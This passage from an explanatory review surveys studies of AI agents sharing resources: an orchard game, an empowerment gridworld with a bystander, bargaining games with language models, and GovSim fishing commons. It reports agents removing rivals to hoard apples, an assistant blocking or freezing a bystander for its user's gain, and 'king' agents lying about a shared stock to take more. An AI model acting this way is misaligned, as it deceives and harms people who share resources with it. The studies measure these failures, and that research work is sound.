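| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' rewards |
| Sustainability | The average step at which agents collect their apples |
| Peace | The average number of agents on the board at each step |

The peace score is 12 if none of the 12 agents is ever removed from the board, and 10.8 if each agent is removed for 100 of the 1,000 steps.

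A single agent on a small board learned to harvest sustainably, since only it would have fewer apples later if it stripped the trees. A group of agents went through three phases. For about 900 rounds, they wandered, picked apples they came across and left plenty behind. Then they learned to harvest well and began emptying the orchard about halfway through each round. At the low point, they collected fewer than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 rounds, efficiency and sustainability began to recover, and both eventually rose slightly above their starting levels.

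The recovery came from agents removing one another with the beam, not from restraint. They learned to do this first when apples were very scarce and later when they were more plentiful. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the trees had time to recover. Peace fell steadily while efficiency and sustainability rose. When the researchers disabled the beam, harvesting was much less sustainable. *Gossip Agents* (2026) likewise summarises the earlier finding as agents sustaining the orchard by excluding competitors.

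Efficiency and sustainability could be misleading in a test with people. Suppose six of the twelve harvesters were people. The agents could raise both measures by keeping the people out of the game, since an apple adds the same amount to the total whoever picks it. Only the peace measure and a comparison of the two groups' harvests would show which group had gone without apples to keep the orchard healthy.

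Two further experiments show how exclusion leads to inequality. In one of them, only a single agent out of twelve had a beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested there without exhausting the trees, while the other eleven usually stripped the rest of the board. The agent with the beam collected more apples than the others. It also managed its trees better, but it had no competitors for them.

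In the other experiment, all twelve agents had beams, and the researchers varied the walls. Inequality was higher on boards with walled regions that had a single entrance, which is easy to guard. The first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up when all the regions were equally productive, but never did when one region had denser apples. On boards with several entrances or no walls, learning first brought no advantage. The agents all had the same abilities and objective, so the difference in inequality came from the layout.

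Late in training, each agent did better by using the beam, whatever the others did. But the average harvest was highest when seven of them did not use it, so the agents' individual incentives led to more conflict than was good for the group. Perolat and colleagues note that participants in laboratory experiments have also divided a shared resource into territories. But people might settle such a conflict differently, because they can bargain, build a consensus or appeal to an official, and the agents in the commons game cannot.

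### Giving agents a stake in one another's harvest

Later researchers used variants of this game to study what would make agents hold back. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained groups of two to seven agents in a variant called Commons Harvest. Groups of up to four kept the orchard productive, but larger groups emptied it. As with Hardin's herdsmen, each agent in a larger group bears a smaller share of the harm it causes by taking more.

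Willis and colleagues then had each of the seven agents keep a fixed fraction of its reward and divide the rest equally among the other six. The group's total averaged 208 points when agents kept 46% of their own reward, 295 when they kept 33%, and 540 when they kept 29%. At 29%, each of the other six receives about 12%, so an agent still values its own apple more than twice as much as any one neighbour's.

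Weighting the training objective towards fairness has also helped. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), most agents trained this way reached a lower Gini coefficient in Commons Harvest, with total harvests at least as large. Methods that change the objective can be fragile, however. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports that one of its variants collapsed into beam fights when training ran for twice the usual time. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenSocialJax* that every team of language models eventually emptied a similar orchard, though the stronger models took longer.

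A designer cannot change the motivations of people who use the same resource as the agents, but can require the agents to share rewards with one another and can decide whether an agent's objective includes those people.

### An assistant, its user and a bystander

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied an assistant whose objective includes the user it serves but leaves out a bystander. They built a set of gridworlds called Disempower-Grid, which they revised in 2026, where the bystander pursues its own goal on the same board. The user and the bystander each earn 1 point for reaching their own goal, and neither one's reward depends on the other's, so one can gain without the other losing. On the original boards, they can even stand on the goal square together.

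They do have to share the space. The user and the bystander cannot walk through walls, boxes or each other, and they can't move the boxes. Only the assistant can do that. Yang and colleagues gave it different powers on different boards:

- It could walk around and push the boxes next to it.
- It could walk around and both push and pull them.
- It had no body and could move any box on the board.
- It could move any box and also freeze the bystander in place, for four steps in the original version.

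An assistant often does not know what its user wants. One proposed solution is to have it increase the user's empowerment, which is how much the user's actions determine what happens next. The formal definition uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

empowerment in state s = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is the user's sequence of actions, S′ is the state some steps later, and the maximum is over all the ways the user could choose its actions. Suppose the user can step in four directions, each leading to a different square. The action determines the square, so if all four actions are equally likely, the mutual information is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If boxes block two of the directions, trying to move either way leaves the user where it was, and the mutual information with the same equal chances falls to 1.5 bits. If boxes block all four directions,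 it is zero.

Finding the maximum takes a great deal of computation, so Yang and colleagues estimate a simpler quantity. Their program tries each of the user's k possible first actions in turn, has everyone move at random from then on, and records where the user ends up:

estimate = (1/k) Σₐ Σₛ Pₐ(s) log [Pₐ(s) / P(s)]

Pₐ(s) is the chance of ending on square s after first action a, and P(s) is the average of Pₐ(s) over all first actions. The estimate is high when different first actions lead to different squares.

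The same calculation for the bystander gives a measure of harm, with a reference assistant that acts at random as the baseline:

bystander's loss = bystander's empowerment with a random assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

Because the assistant's objective counts only the user, such losses can occur even when the two people's goals don't conflict. Suppose one action would leave the user with 1.50 bits of empowerment and the bystander with 2, and another would leave the user with 1.51 bits and the bystander with none. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment will choose the second. If both actions gave the user 1.50 bits, the objective would favour neither, and the assistant's choice would depend on accidents of training. A bystander is safe only if the assistant's actions for the user don't affect the bystander, or if the actions that serve the user best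 happen to be harmless.

One of the original boards shows this indifference. The user starts in a corner, with the assistant and a box in the way, and the bystander has to leave through a hallway. The assistant learned to push the box to the right, which freed the user but blocked the hallway. Stepping aside without pushing the box would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but never did.

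On another board, an assistant that could push but not pull helped its user less than one that could do both, but it harmed the bystander about as much. Yang and colleagues found similar results when they replaced empowerment with three simpler objectives, such as the number of squares the user could reach.

### How often the bystander lost

Hand-made boards can show that a failure is possible but provide little evidence of how common it is. Yang and colleagues first generated 110 variations of the hallway board by moving the keys and goals, and the bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box. All 110 boards had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so the experiment thoroughly tested only one kind of layout.

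The 2026 revision has a broader design, with 100 layouts on 5×5 boards for each of four levels of assistant capability. Yang and colleagues trained each assistant on one of two objectives. Some assistants maximised the user's empowerment without knowing anyone's goal, while others knew the user's goal and maximised the user's chance of reaching it. The bystander was worse off in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's capability and objective. Knowing the user's goal did not solve the problem, since that information is not about the bystander.

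The way the program generates layouts affects these percentages. It looks for a starting square with few open neighbours, puts the user there and places boxes around it. It then finds the bystander's shortest path to its goal and keeps the remaining boxes off that path. The user therefore starts trapped, while the bystander can reach its goal. This is a sensible way to find failures, because the assistant has to move something to be useful and the bystander has a clear path to lose. But the 27% and 96% rates are for boards of this kind. On an open board where nobody needs a box moved, the bystander would presumably lose less often.

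The bystander lost out in four ways:

- **An occupied goal.** The assistant stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach, or left a box there.
- **A narrowed passage.** The assistant moved a box out of the user's way and into a route the bystander needed.
- **A trap left in place.** The assistant did nothing about boxes that hemmed the bystander in.
- **Freezing.** The assistant used its power to stop the bystander from moving.

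The first two are forms of monopolising, and the bystander could have used the same goal or passage without costing the user anything.

Leaving a trap in place is less objectionable than building one. An assistant that builds a trap harms the bystander, but if the boxes were there from the start, leaving them makes the bystander no worse off than it would have been alone. Leaving them counts as a loss only because an assistant moving at random would sometimes have knocked them aside.

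Freezing the bystander looks the most hostile, and the assistant did it more as training went on, even though nobody rewarded it for harming the bystander. Freezing coincided with greater empowerment for the user, which may be partly due to how the program estimates empowerment. The program has the bystander move at random, so the bystander can block the user and make the results of the user's actions less predictable, and freezing removes this noise. If this is right, an assistant with a better model of the bystander would find freezing less useful, though it could still freeze a bystander who was about to step into the user's path.

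### Counting both parties

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on the 106 variations of the hallway board where the user-only assistant had done harm. The bystander's empowerment rose during training in about half of them and did not change significantly in the others. The bystander also earned more reward than with the user-only assistant.

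The gain came mostly from undoing harm. In layouts where the bystander's empowerment rose, it ended only about 2% above its level with a random assistant. In the other layouts, it was 0.6% below that level, a difference that could be due to chance.

The user received a significantly lower reward with the joint assistant than under the user-only objective. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), a conference abstract from the same project, had described extensions of this kind as a way to empower one person without harming another. Whether the user was harmed depends on the comparison, because on the original hallway board the user still did better with the joint assistant than with a random one. The user lost part of the benefit of having an assistant, and some of that benefit had come from making the bystander worse off.

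Still, an assistant that helps its user much less may find no buyers, and some of the reduction in help may have been unnecessary. On the hallway board, the assistant could free the user without blocking anyone. An objective that ruled out only serious harm to bystanders might preserve more of the user's benefit than one that gives both people equal weight, but the experiments did not test this. Yang and colleagues also point out that with several bystanders, the assistant would have to know what actions each of them could take.

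Adding the two values together has another drawback, because a large gain for one person can make up for any loss to the other. If two people have 2 bits each, the sum is 4, and it is still 4 if one has 4 bits and the other has none. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a total that falls when power becomes more unequal:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

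Here, I is each person's power in bits, the sum is over the people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power. With ξ = 1, the equal division scores 1 and the unequal one scores about −0.09. Under this rule, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one of them can justify taking the other's last bit. The proposal is theoretical, and nobody has yet shown how much help a user would lose under it.

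Heitzig and Potham also object to measuring power by mutual information. A person can have many predictable options but none that serves a goal they might care about. People also make mistakes, and having very many options can leave them less able to get what they want. Heitzig and Potham therefore base their own measure of individual power on how likely a person is to attain each of many possible goals, given how people actually behave.

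### What depends on the measure

Yang and colleagues' estimate covers the next three steps. Opposite corners of a 5×5 board are eight steps apart, so a blocked passage on the far side may not affect the bystander's score until the bystander gets close to it. The score is also the same whether a square is blocked for three steps or permanently. A four-step freeze covers all three steps, so a bystander the assistant has just frozen scores zero, as if it would never move again.

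The short horizon also affects what the assistant learns. An assistant that looked further ahead might keep the hallway clear because its own user could need it later, and the bystander would benefit by accident. It might just as easily find more elaborate ways to clear space for the user. The assistant that maximises the user's chance of reaching a known goal is trained without this horizon, so three-step planning cannot be the cause of its harmful behaviour.

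Because the estimate has everyone move at random, it also counts an assistant parked in a doorway as likely to move away, which understates the harm done by an assistant that has learned to stay there. The bystander's reward is a check on both problems because it records whether the bystander reached its goal during a 50-step episode. On the original boards, the bystander's reward fell along with its empowerment, so the loss there was not only a product of the estimate.

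The random reference assistant can bias the results in either direction. It sometimes gets in the bystander's way, which hides some of the harm that a comparison with no assistant would show. It may also free a trapped bystander, which makes a trained assistant that leaves the boxes alone look harmful. Adding a second reference assistant that never moves would be easy, and it would separate the harm the trained assistant causes from the help it fails to give.

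The bystander's fixed behaviour matters most when estimating harm to people, because a real person could respond to the assistant. Someone facing a blocked hallway could push the box back, which might reduce the loss or only replace it with lost time and effort, which neither empowerment nor reward measures. People might also retaliate by blocking the user, in which case the assistant's behaviour would harm the user too. The percentages from Disempower-Grid are therefore not estimates of how often assistants would harm people in a home or an office.

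The hallway board supports a narrower conclusion that doesn't depend on any of these choices. The assistant closed a passage that was open at the start, and the user would have done just as well if it had stayed open.

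## Bargaining games over a sum of money

Two parties can divide a sum of money in a single decision, and economists have decades of human results to compare with an agent's choices. If there are 100 points to divide, how much a selfish player can keep depends on how the other player is allowed to respond.

### The three games

In the dictator game, the second player must accept any split the first player chooses. A purely selfish first player would keep all 100 points, but people give away 28 on average.

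In the ultimatum game, the first player (the proposer) offers the second (the responder) a share of 100 points. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept even one point, because it is better than nothing, so a selfish proposer would offer one and keep 99. People offer about 40 on average, and their most common offer is 50. Responders reject 16% of offers in the human results that Bin Tareaf uses for comparison. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) note that people often reject offers below 20.

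A player may make a large offer in the ultimatum game to avoid rejection rather than out of generosity. In the dictator game, the recipient cannot reject the offer, so the difference between a player's offers in the two games roughly measures how much of the ultimatum offer was meant to avoid rejection.

With alternating offers, a responder who rejects can make a counteroffer, but delay costs both players something. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) use a three-stage version in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, an experiment at the University of Osaka. The first player makes the offers in stages 1 and 3, and the second player makes the offer in stage 2. With each delay, the first player's points fall to 60% of their previous value and the second player's fall to 40%. To find what selfish players would do, one works backwards:

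- **Stage 3.** The first player offers almost nothing and keeps nearly 100 points, worth 36 after two delays (100 × 0.6 × 0.6).
- **Stage 2.** The second player has to match that 36, which takes an offer of 60 points (60 × 0.6 = 36). The second player keeps 40, worth 16 after one delay (40 × 0.4).
- **Stage 1.** The first player offers 16, and the second player accepts because waiting would bring no more.

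A selfish first player therefore opens by offering 16 and keeps 84. Almost everyone in the Osaka experiment offered more than that.

### Language models as dictators and proposers

Language models usually give away more than people do in the dictator game. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to split sums such as $10 with another participant. Most models typically split the money evenly and otherwise tended to give away more than half, although Qwen was more often selfish. Small changes in wording also affected the split. For example, Gemini gave away far more when the prompt gave the unit as "BTC" than when it spelled out "Bitcoin". No real participant received the money, and the models lost nothing by giving half of it away.

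Polachek and colleagues had ten models play both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, with stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees. A player who cares only about money should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game, where the other side can reject the offer, as in the dictator game, where it can't. Five models offered more in the ultimatum game, as people do. The other five gave away more as dictators, which is hard to explain as either caution or consistent generosity. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the selfish player of theory. It gave almost nothing as dictator, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee. Its written reasoning included how little it could offer without being rejected.

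The rupee stakes came from an earlier experiment in villages in Northeast India, where proposers offered a smaller share as the sum grew. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the same steady decline, and its offers were much lower than the villagers'. Most of the models offered more when prompted to act like a human, even though many were already offering more than the villagers had.

### Three patterns in the ultimatum game

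Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models with stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. Each model acted as proposer in some trials, and in others named the smallest share it would accept as responder. The prompt described the other side as either a person or another AI model. The model either played for its own money or advised a person whose money was at stake. The researchers asked for 50 independent answers for each combination of conditions.

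| Model | Average offer (% of the sum) | Average minimum accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |

Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three patterns. In the first, the model maximises its payoff. GPT-5 mini mostly did this, and in one answer it recommended offering 1% because a rational responder would accept anything above zero. In the second, human-like pattern, the model offers about half, as DeepSeek usually did when the responder was a person. In the third, the model gives away more than half. The smaller Llama and Mistral did this on average, and Mistral once advised a person to keep $1 of $10 and give $9 to an AI model.

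Averages can mislead because a single model could make very different offers in different settings. The larger Llama's average offer of 44% looks human, but Araujo and Uhlig estimate that, with $10 at stake and another AI as responder, it offered about 92% when playing for itself and about 20% when advising a person. DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and the smaller Llama also offered less when advising someone. A test in which a model plays for itself may therefore make it look more generous than it would be with a principal's money.

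Most of the models made different offers to people than to other models, but not all of them offered people more. On average, DeepSeek offered people 27 percentage points more than it offered other models, the smaller Llama 13 more, and GPT-5 mini and Mistral about 7 more. Gemma offered people 24 points less, and the larger Llama showed no clear difference. The gap also depended on the size of the sum. According to the most detailed regression, DeepSeek playing for itself offered people half at every stake, but offered another model 54% of $10 and only 6% of $10,000. Gemma offered a person less than a model when dividing $10 (11% against 50%), but more when dividing $10,000 (29% against 5%).

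Araujo and Uhlig also calculate that every model gave up a large part of the money it could have earned. They suspect that training models to be helpful and polite is partly responsible, but they didn't compare models before and after such training. A proposer can lose money by being generous, but also by offering so little that the responder refuses. When DeepSeek advised a person dividing money with an AI, it recommended offering about 10%. That was below the minimum it had named as responder in the same situation, so by the researchers' calculation the person would have earned nothing.

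### People bargaining with a GPT-based agent

Every bargain in the Osaka experiment involved at least one person, and participants were paid according to the result. Fu and colleagues recruited 78 participants, mostly students, and assigned 26 to each of three conditions. Everyone played ten rounds of the three-stage game over 100 points, and roles were assigned at random each round. In the first condition, people bargained with one another. In the second, they bargained in real time with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and knew that its points would not count towards anyone's pay. In the third, the agent's earnings could go to another participant.

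| | Person against person | Person against agent | Agent's earnings could go to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people rejected | 15 of 102 | 18 of 129 | 3 of 126 |
| Average final points for a person moving first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Average final points for a person moving second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
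| First player's share of the final total, when a person moved first | 57.5% | 62.4% | 61.5% |

People offered the agent about three and a half points less than they offered one another. The agent opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of its 260 rounds as first player, so it was slightly more generous to people than they were to it. Averaged over both roles, people earned 46.5 points per round against the agent and 44.7 against another person. By this comparison, the agent took no more than a human opponent would have. Part of the difference in earnings arose because 11 of the 130 rounds between people ended without agreement, leaving both players with nothing.

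The agent's offer of 40 was close to the human average, but it doesn't seem to have come from a concern for fairness. Fu and colleagues asked the same model for 260 more opening offers, with reasons. It offered 40 in about three-quarters of them and 16, the offer a selfish player would make, in a tenth. Its reasons were mostly about how much the other side would lose by waiting and rarely mentioned equality. As responder, the model was stricter than a selfish player, who would accept anything above 16. In separate trials, it accepted an offer of 24 only 30% of the time and an offer of 30 only 62% of the time.

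### Whether people mind a machine's gain

In the second condition, every point the agent won was worthless. People still rejected 14% of its offers below 50, almost the same rate as for offers from a person, even though rejecting them cost money. Those who made a counteroffer had nearly always turned down 40 points, and they asked to keep about 81 on average, worth only 32 after the delay. So some people will give up money to stop a machine from getting the bigger share, even when nobody benefits from that share.

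This resistance faded in the later rounds, when people accepted nearly all of the agent's low offers but continued to reject some from human opponents. They also reported less anger and disappointment with the agent than with human opponents. An earlier experiment that Fu and colleagues cite found instead that people rejected disadvantageous offers from AI more often than similar offers from humans.

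The third condition tested whether it matters who gets the agent's gain. After the session, the computer picked one round for payment. Participants had a 50% chance of receiving their own earnings from that round, and otherwise received what an agent had earned in the same role against a different participant. Rejecting the agent's offer could therefore take money from a stranger in the room, and rejections fell from 14% to 2%.

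People became more willing to accept a low offer in this condition, but they did not offer the agent any more than before. Fu and colleagues suggest that the advantage of moving first outweighed any concern for the other participant. It's also unclear how much of the change came from concern for a stranger. The researchers told participants that their own pay might depend on an agent's earnings, but participants had to infer that the agent's points might go to someone else. Some may have accepted low offers in the hope that others would do the same for them. Most participants reported understanding the rule, but many said it had little influence on their decisions.

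A much larger experiment also suggests that mentioning a human beneficiary does little to improve people's offers. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played in groups of three, where any two players could agree to divide 12 points and leave out the third. All the players were human, but their opponents saw some of them labelled as AI. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round. Most of the gap came from smaller shares in the deals they joined, and the rest from being left out more often.

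The gap was £0.160 per round when the instructions described the AI players as independent and £0.148 when the AI players were said to be acting for a human. The data are consistent with a modest effect of the description, but not with one that removes most of the gap. If people treat real agents the same way, someone who sends an agent to bargain could get a worse deal just because the other side knows it is an agent.

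### Equal totals in a trading game

Splitting a fixed sum leaves out trades that make both sides better off. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, by Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), studies such trades in a game for three players, who each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each of the other colours, so a player who values blue chips at $0.20 can profitably sell them to one who values them at $0.90. Players take turns proposing trades, with nine proposals in all.

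The researchers recruited 216 people and then gave the same starting positions to language models and to Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program written for this game that lists the values its opponents might have, rules out those that conflict with their decisions, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. People, GPT-4o and Bayesian agents each played only with their own kind, so the study has no data on trades between people and agents.

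In the version with three colours, groups of people captured 59% of the largest possible total gain and groups of GPT-4o agents captured 62%. The Bayesian groups did best, at 74% to 80% depending on the number of colours. Judged by total surplus alone, GPT-4o would look like a good substitute for a human trader. But the two traded in very different ways:

- **People** tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips, usually at a profit to themselves, and others often turned them down.
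- **GPT-4o** often offered more chips than it asked for, sometimes at a loss. The other GPT-4o agents readily accepted, but it used up chips early that it could have traded better later.
- **Bayesian agents** asked for more chips than they offered. They met frequent rejections but still ended up with the most.

The total can hide these differences because the price of a trade only shifts gain between the two players. Suppose the player who values blue at $0.20 sells two blue chips to the player who values them at $0.90. If the price is one green chip, the seller gains $0.10 and the buyer gains $1.30. If the price is three green chips, the seller gains $1.10 and the buyer gains $0.30. The total is $1.40 in both cases.

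Identical agents make similar concessions to one another, so the concessions may roughly cancel out. In a mixed group, they might not. A person whose agent traded like GPT-4o could lose steadily to someone using a Bayesian agent, even while the group's total surplus stayed high. Qian and colleagues warn of the same danger, and add that people might bargain harder once they learned that an agent gives in easily. Their language models date from 2024, so current ones may trade differently, but total surplus doesn't show how the gains are divided, whichever model is used.

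### Recalled answers and missing stocks

Qian and colleagues designed a new game partly so that it would not be in the models' training data. The dictator and ultimatum games appear in many textbooks and papers, so a model that offers 40 or 50 may be repeating the usual human result. To check for this, Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejected an offer would receive 40 points. A player that follows the payoffs should reject any offer below 40, while one that repeats the standard result would accept anything above about a third of the total.

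Only one of the twelve small models in the study set the right threshold, a DeepSeek-R1 model that was also the only one trained specifically to reason. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of 30 and below but accepted 33 and 37, which looks like recall of the human threshold. Other failures had nothing to do with recall. Qwen3-8B, for example, accepted every offer, even offers of 10 when refusing would have given it 40.

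Araujo and Uhlig think, based on the reasons the models gave, that copying from the literature plays little or no part in their results. But they warn that such reasons are not reliable evidence of how a model reached its answer. Changing the payoffs is a better check, and stronger models may well pass it. Even then, the models are only stating how they would divide a hypothetical $10,000, and they might divide real money differently when acting for someone who wants as much as possible.

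The Osaka experiment is better evidence about people, who gained or lost money with each decision. It supports the limited conclusion that an agent given only the rules offered students about as much as they offered one another. Fu and colleagues did not instruct the agent to bargain hard, as a company might. They cite a study of bargaining over supply contracts in which model-run suppliers shifted surplus to themselves under some conditions.

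All of these games also start each round with a new sum of money, so an agent's offers don't show whether it would conserve a stock that regrows, such as a fishery.

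## Simulated commons shared only by language models

In GovSim, a fishing test that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, five language-model agents fish a shared lake for up to a simulated year. The prompts call the agents fishermen, but no person takes part.

### A year on the lake

The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, the most it can hold. Every month follows the same steps:

1. Each agent privately chooses how many tons to catch.
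2. The program carries out all the catches at once and tells everyone what each agent caught.
3. The agents talk. They can complain, make promises or propose a limit, but nothing binds them to what they agree.
4. The fish left in the lake double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can catch anything more.

If five agents each catch 10 tons of fish from a lake that holds 100, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, so the agents can repeat this catch indefinitely. If they each catch 15 tons, the remaining 25 tons regrow to only 50. They can then take at most 5 tons each without shrinking the stock. Catching 15 tons each again would require 75 tons, which is more than the 50 in the lake.

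A single agent still has the same reason to exceed the limit that Hardin's herdsmen had. If it catches 15 tons while the others catch 10, the remaining 45 tons grow to 90, and the sustainable catch for the next month falls from 50 tons to 45. If the agents share that loss equally, each catches 1 ton less, but the agent that exceeded the limit has already gained 5.

Piatti and colleagues recorded how many months the stock lasted and how many tons each agent caught. An agent that takes 10 tons every month for 12 months catches 120. They also scored each group for over-use and for equality, the latter out of 100. Two other versions of the game, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

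The fifteen models tested are now old. GPT-4o did best, but its groups lasted the full 12 months in only 53% of runs and caught an average of 66 tons per agent. Most of the smaller models emptied the resource in the first month, before the agents had a chance to talk. In later months, groups that could talk over-used the resource less, and most of their conversation was negotiation.

Piatti and colleagues attributed most of the failures to models not working out the long-term effects of their catches. Groups lasted much longer when the prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. But the added sentence also stated the sustainable limit for that month, so the improvement may have come as much from being given the limit as from moral reasoning.

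### The reproduction and newer models

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing game with many of the same models and some newer ones. Each retested model succeeded or failed as it had in the original study. They also tried groups that mixed two models.

| Group | Months the lake lasted | Tons per agent | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
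| Five GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 120.0 | 100 |
| Five DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 119.4 | 99.7 |
| Five GPT-4o | 12 | 71.3 | 98.5 |
| Five GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 20.0 | 100 |
| Four DeepSeek-V3, one GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 95.9 | 97.9 |
| Three DeepSeek-V3, two GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | 43.1 | 84.7 |
| Two DeepSeek-V3, three GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 24.0 | 68.6 |

The GPT-4o agents kept the lake healthy partly by leaving fish they could safely have caught. The GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each in the first month and emptied it. When given the extra sentence about everyone doing the same, the GPT-4o-mini agents lasted all 12 months and caught the full 120 tons each. Their equality score was 100 with and without that sentence.

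The results also depended on how the scenario was described. When Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish with household rubbish that the agents had to clear away, nearly all the models succeeded, although the mathematics was the same. A model that takes all the fish from the lake may therefore behave quite differently when sharing server capacity or meeting rooms.

Later models often, but not always, manage an equal commons. In a similar game with four agents and a pool of money, GPT-5 and o3 lasted all 12 rounds in every run, while o4-mini did so in two of five. Among smaller open-weight models, Qwen3-32B preserved the fishing lake in all five runs of one experiment, while with Olmo-3.1-32B the lake collapsed about half the time.

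### Equal shares among copies

GPT-4o-mini scored perfectly on equality because five copies of a model that receive nearly the same prompt are likely to choose the same catch, whether it is sustainable or ruinous. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), no one proposes a limit, but each of five agents works out an equal share of what the lake can regrow and catches 10 tons. The result is fair, but no agent had to give way to one that wanted something different.

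*Kant-Q*, a 2026 paper on learning programs much simpler than language models, shows that a group can conserve a resource without sharing it equally. Five programs learned to fish the same lake by trial and error, with a reward that depended only on the group's total catch. They kept the lake going for all 12 months and averaged 113 tons each, close to the maximum, but their equality score was only 70. An equal split earned no extra reward, so the programs settled on an unequal one. A second method learned a single action for all five programs, so they all caught the same amount, exactly 120 tons each.

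Chance may also explain some of the inequality in a group that empties the lake. When the agents' requests add up to more fish than the lake holds, GovSim allocates the catch one ton at a time, each ton to a randomly chosen agent whose request is not yet filled.

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) built each GovSim team from copies of one model because differences in capability might lead some agents to dominate or exploit others. Using one model helps in a study of how relationships affect a group, but a test of fairness to people needs differences between participants, because people and agents differ in speed, knowledge and goals.

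Groups that mix different models are a little closer to agents sharing a resource with people. A lone GPT-4o-mini took too much in the first month, then cut back after four DeepSeek-V3 agents objected. The DeepSeek agents sometimes took less than their sustainable share to let the lake recover. People in their place might also take less to keep the resource healthy.

None of these games included people, so they cannot measure how much people would lose or how they would respond. The games can reveal weaknesses in the agents, such as emptying a lake that could have supplied fish all year. Agents that sustain the resource have shared it successfully with one another, which is weak evidence that they would leave enough for people. GovSim can accept human players, so researchers could test this directly.

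### One agent with power over the others

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one of four otherwise identical players more power. The players are copies of the same model, which share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds and cannot talk. Whatever they leave in the pool doubles, up to $120. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the whole group leaves. Taking another $3 therefore earns an agent $1 and costs it $0.75, a net gain of $0.25, while each of the others loses $0.75.

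Borah compared four versions of the game:

- **Equal agents.** All four choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each.
- **A boss.** One agent chooses last, after seeing what the others took, with the same $30 limit.
- **A king.** One agent chooses last and can take everything that is left.
- **A king who announces the stock.** The king also tells the others how much is in the pool before they choose, and can lie.

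The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Each figure is from only five runs.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who announces the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

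The GPT-5 groups with a boss are the most useful case for judging fairness. The pool lasted in every run, and the groups used it fully. But the boss took more than an equal share of the sustainable total in every round, while the workers almost never did. Payoff equality was still 0.94 out of 1, partly because payoffs include an equal share of whatever remains in the pool. A researcher who looked only at survival and equality would probably miss the boss's advantage.

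Kings who announced the stock gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most of the models understated the stock, which encourages the others to hold back and leaves more for the king. The titles "king" and "peasant" don't seem to have caused the greed. In the third version, Borah replaced them with neutral names, and the two models tested behaved much as before.

Ignorance cannot explain all of the overuse either. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions, but as king it took about 96% of what the others left, and the pool collapsed after one round. Piatti and colleagues' explanation, that models fail to foresee the consequences, may hold for equal agents but be incomplete when one agent can take everything.

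Borah also compares the kings with 19 people who played that role in an earlier laboratory experiment and took $18.16 on average. In their first round, GPT-4o's kings took $17.40, GPT-5's took $25.80 and GPT-4o-mini's took $72.60. The comparison is weak because the people played only once, whereas the agents had later rounds to consider and so had more reason to limit what they took. Borah also lists $13.41 as the amount left in the pool for the human kings, which is less than they supposedly took, so at least one figure must be mislabelled.

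An agent can be in the boss's position without having the title. For example, a scheduling assistant that can read everyone's bookings and act just before the deadline has the boss's advantage over colleagues who book by hand.

### One greedy member

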